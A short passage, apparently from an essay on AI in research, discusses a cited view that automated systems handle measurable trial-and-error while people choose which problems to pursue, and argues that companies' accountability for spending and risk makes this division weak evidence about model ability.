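Trehan and Chopra describe the same division more generally. Automated systems work well where they can test each attempt against a measurable result, while people choose which problems to pursue and why.

We would expect this arrangement if models were better at solving problems than at formulating them. But it is weak evidence that they are, because a company has other reasons to have its staff set priorities. It has to answer for its spending and the risks it takes, and it may not want to hand those decisions to a model even if the model's research taste were as good as its staff's.
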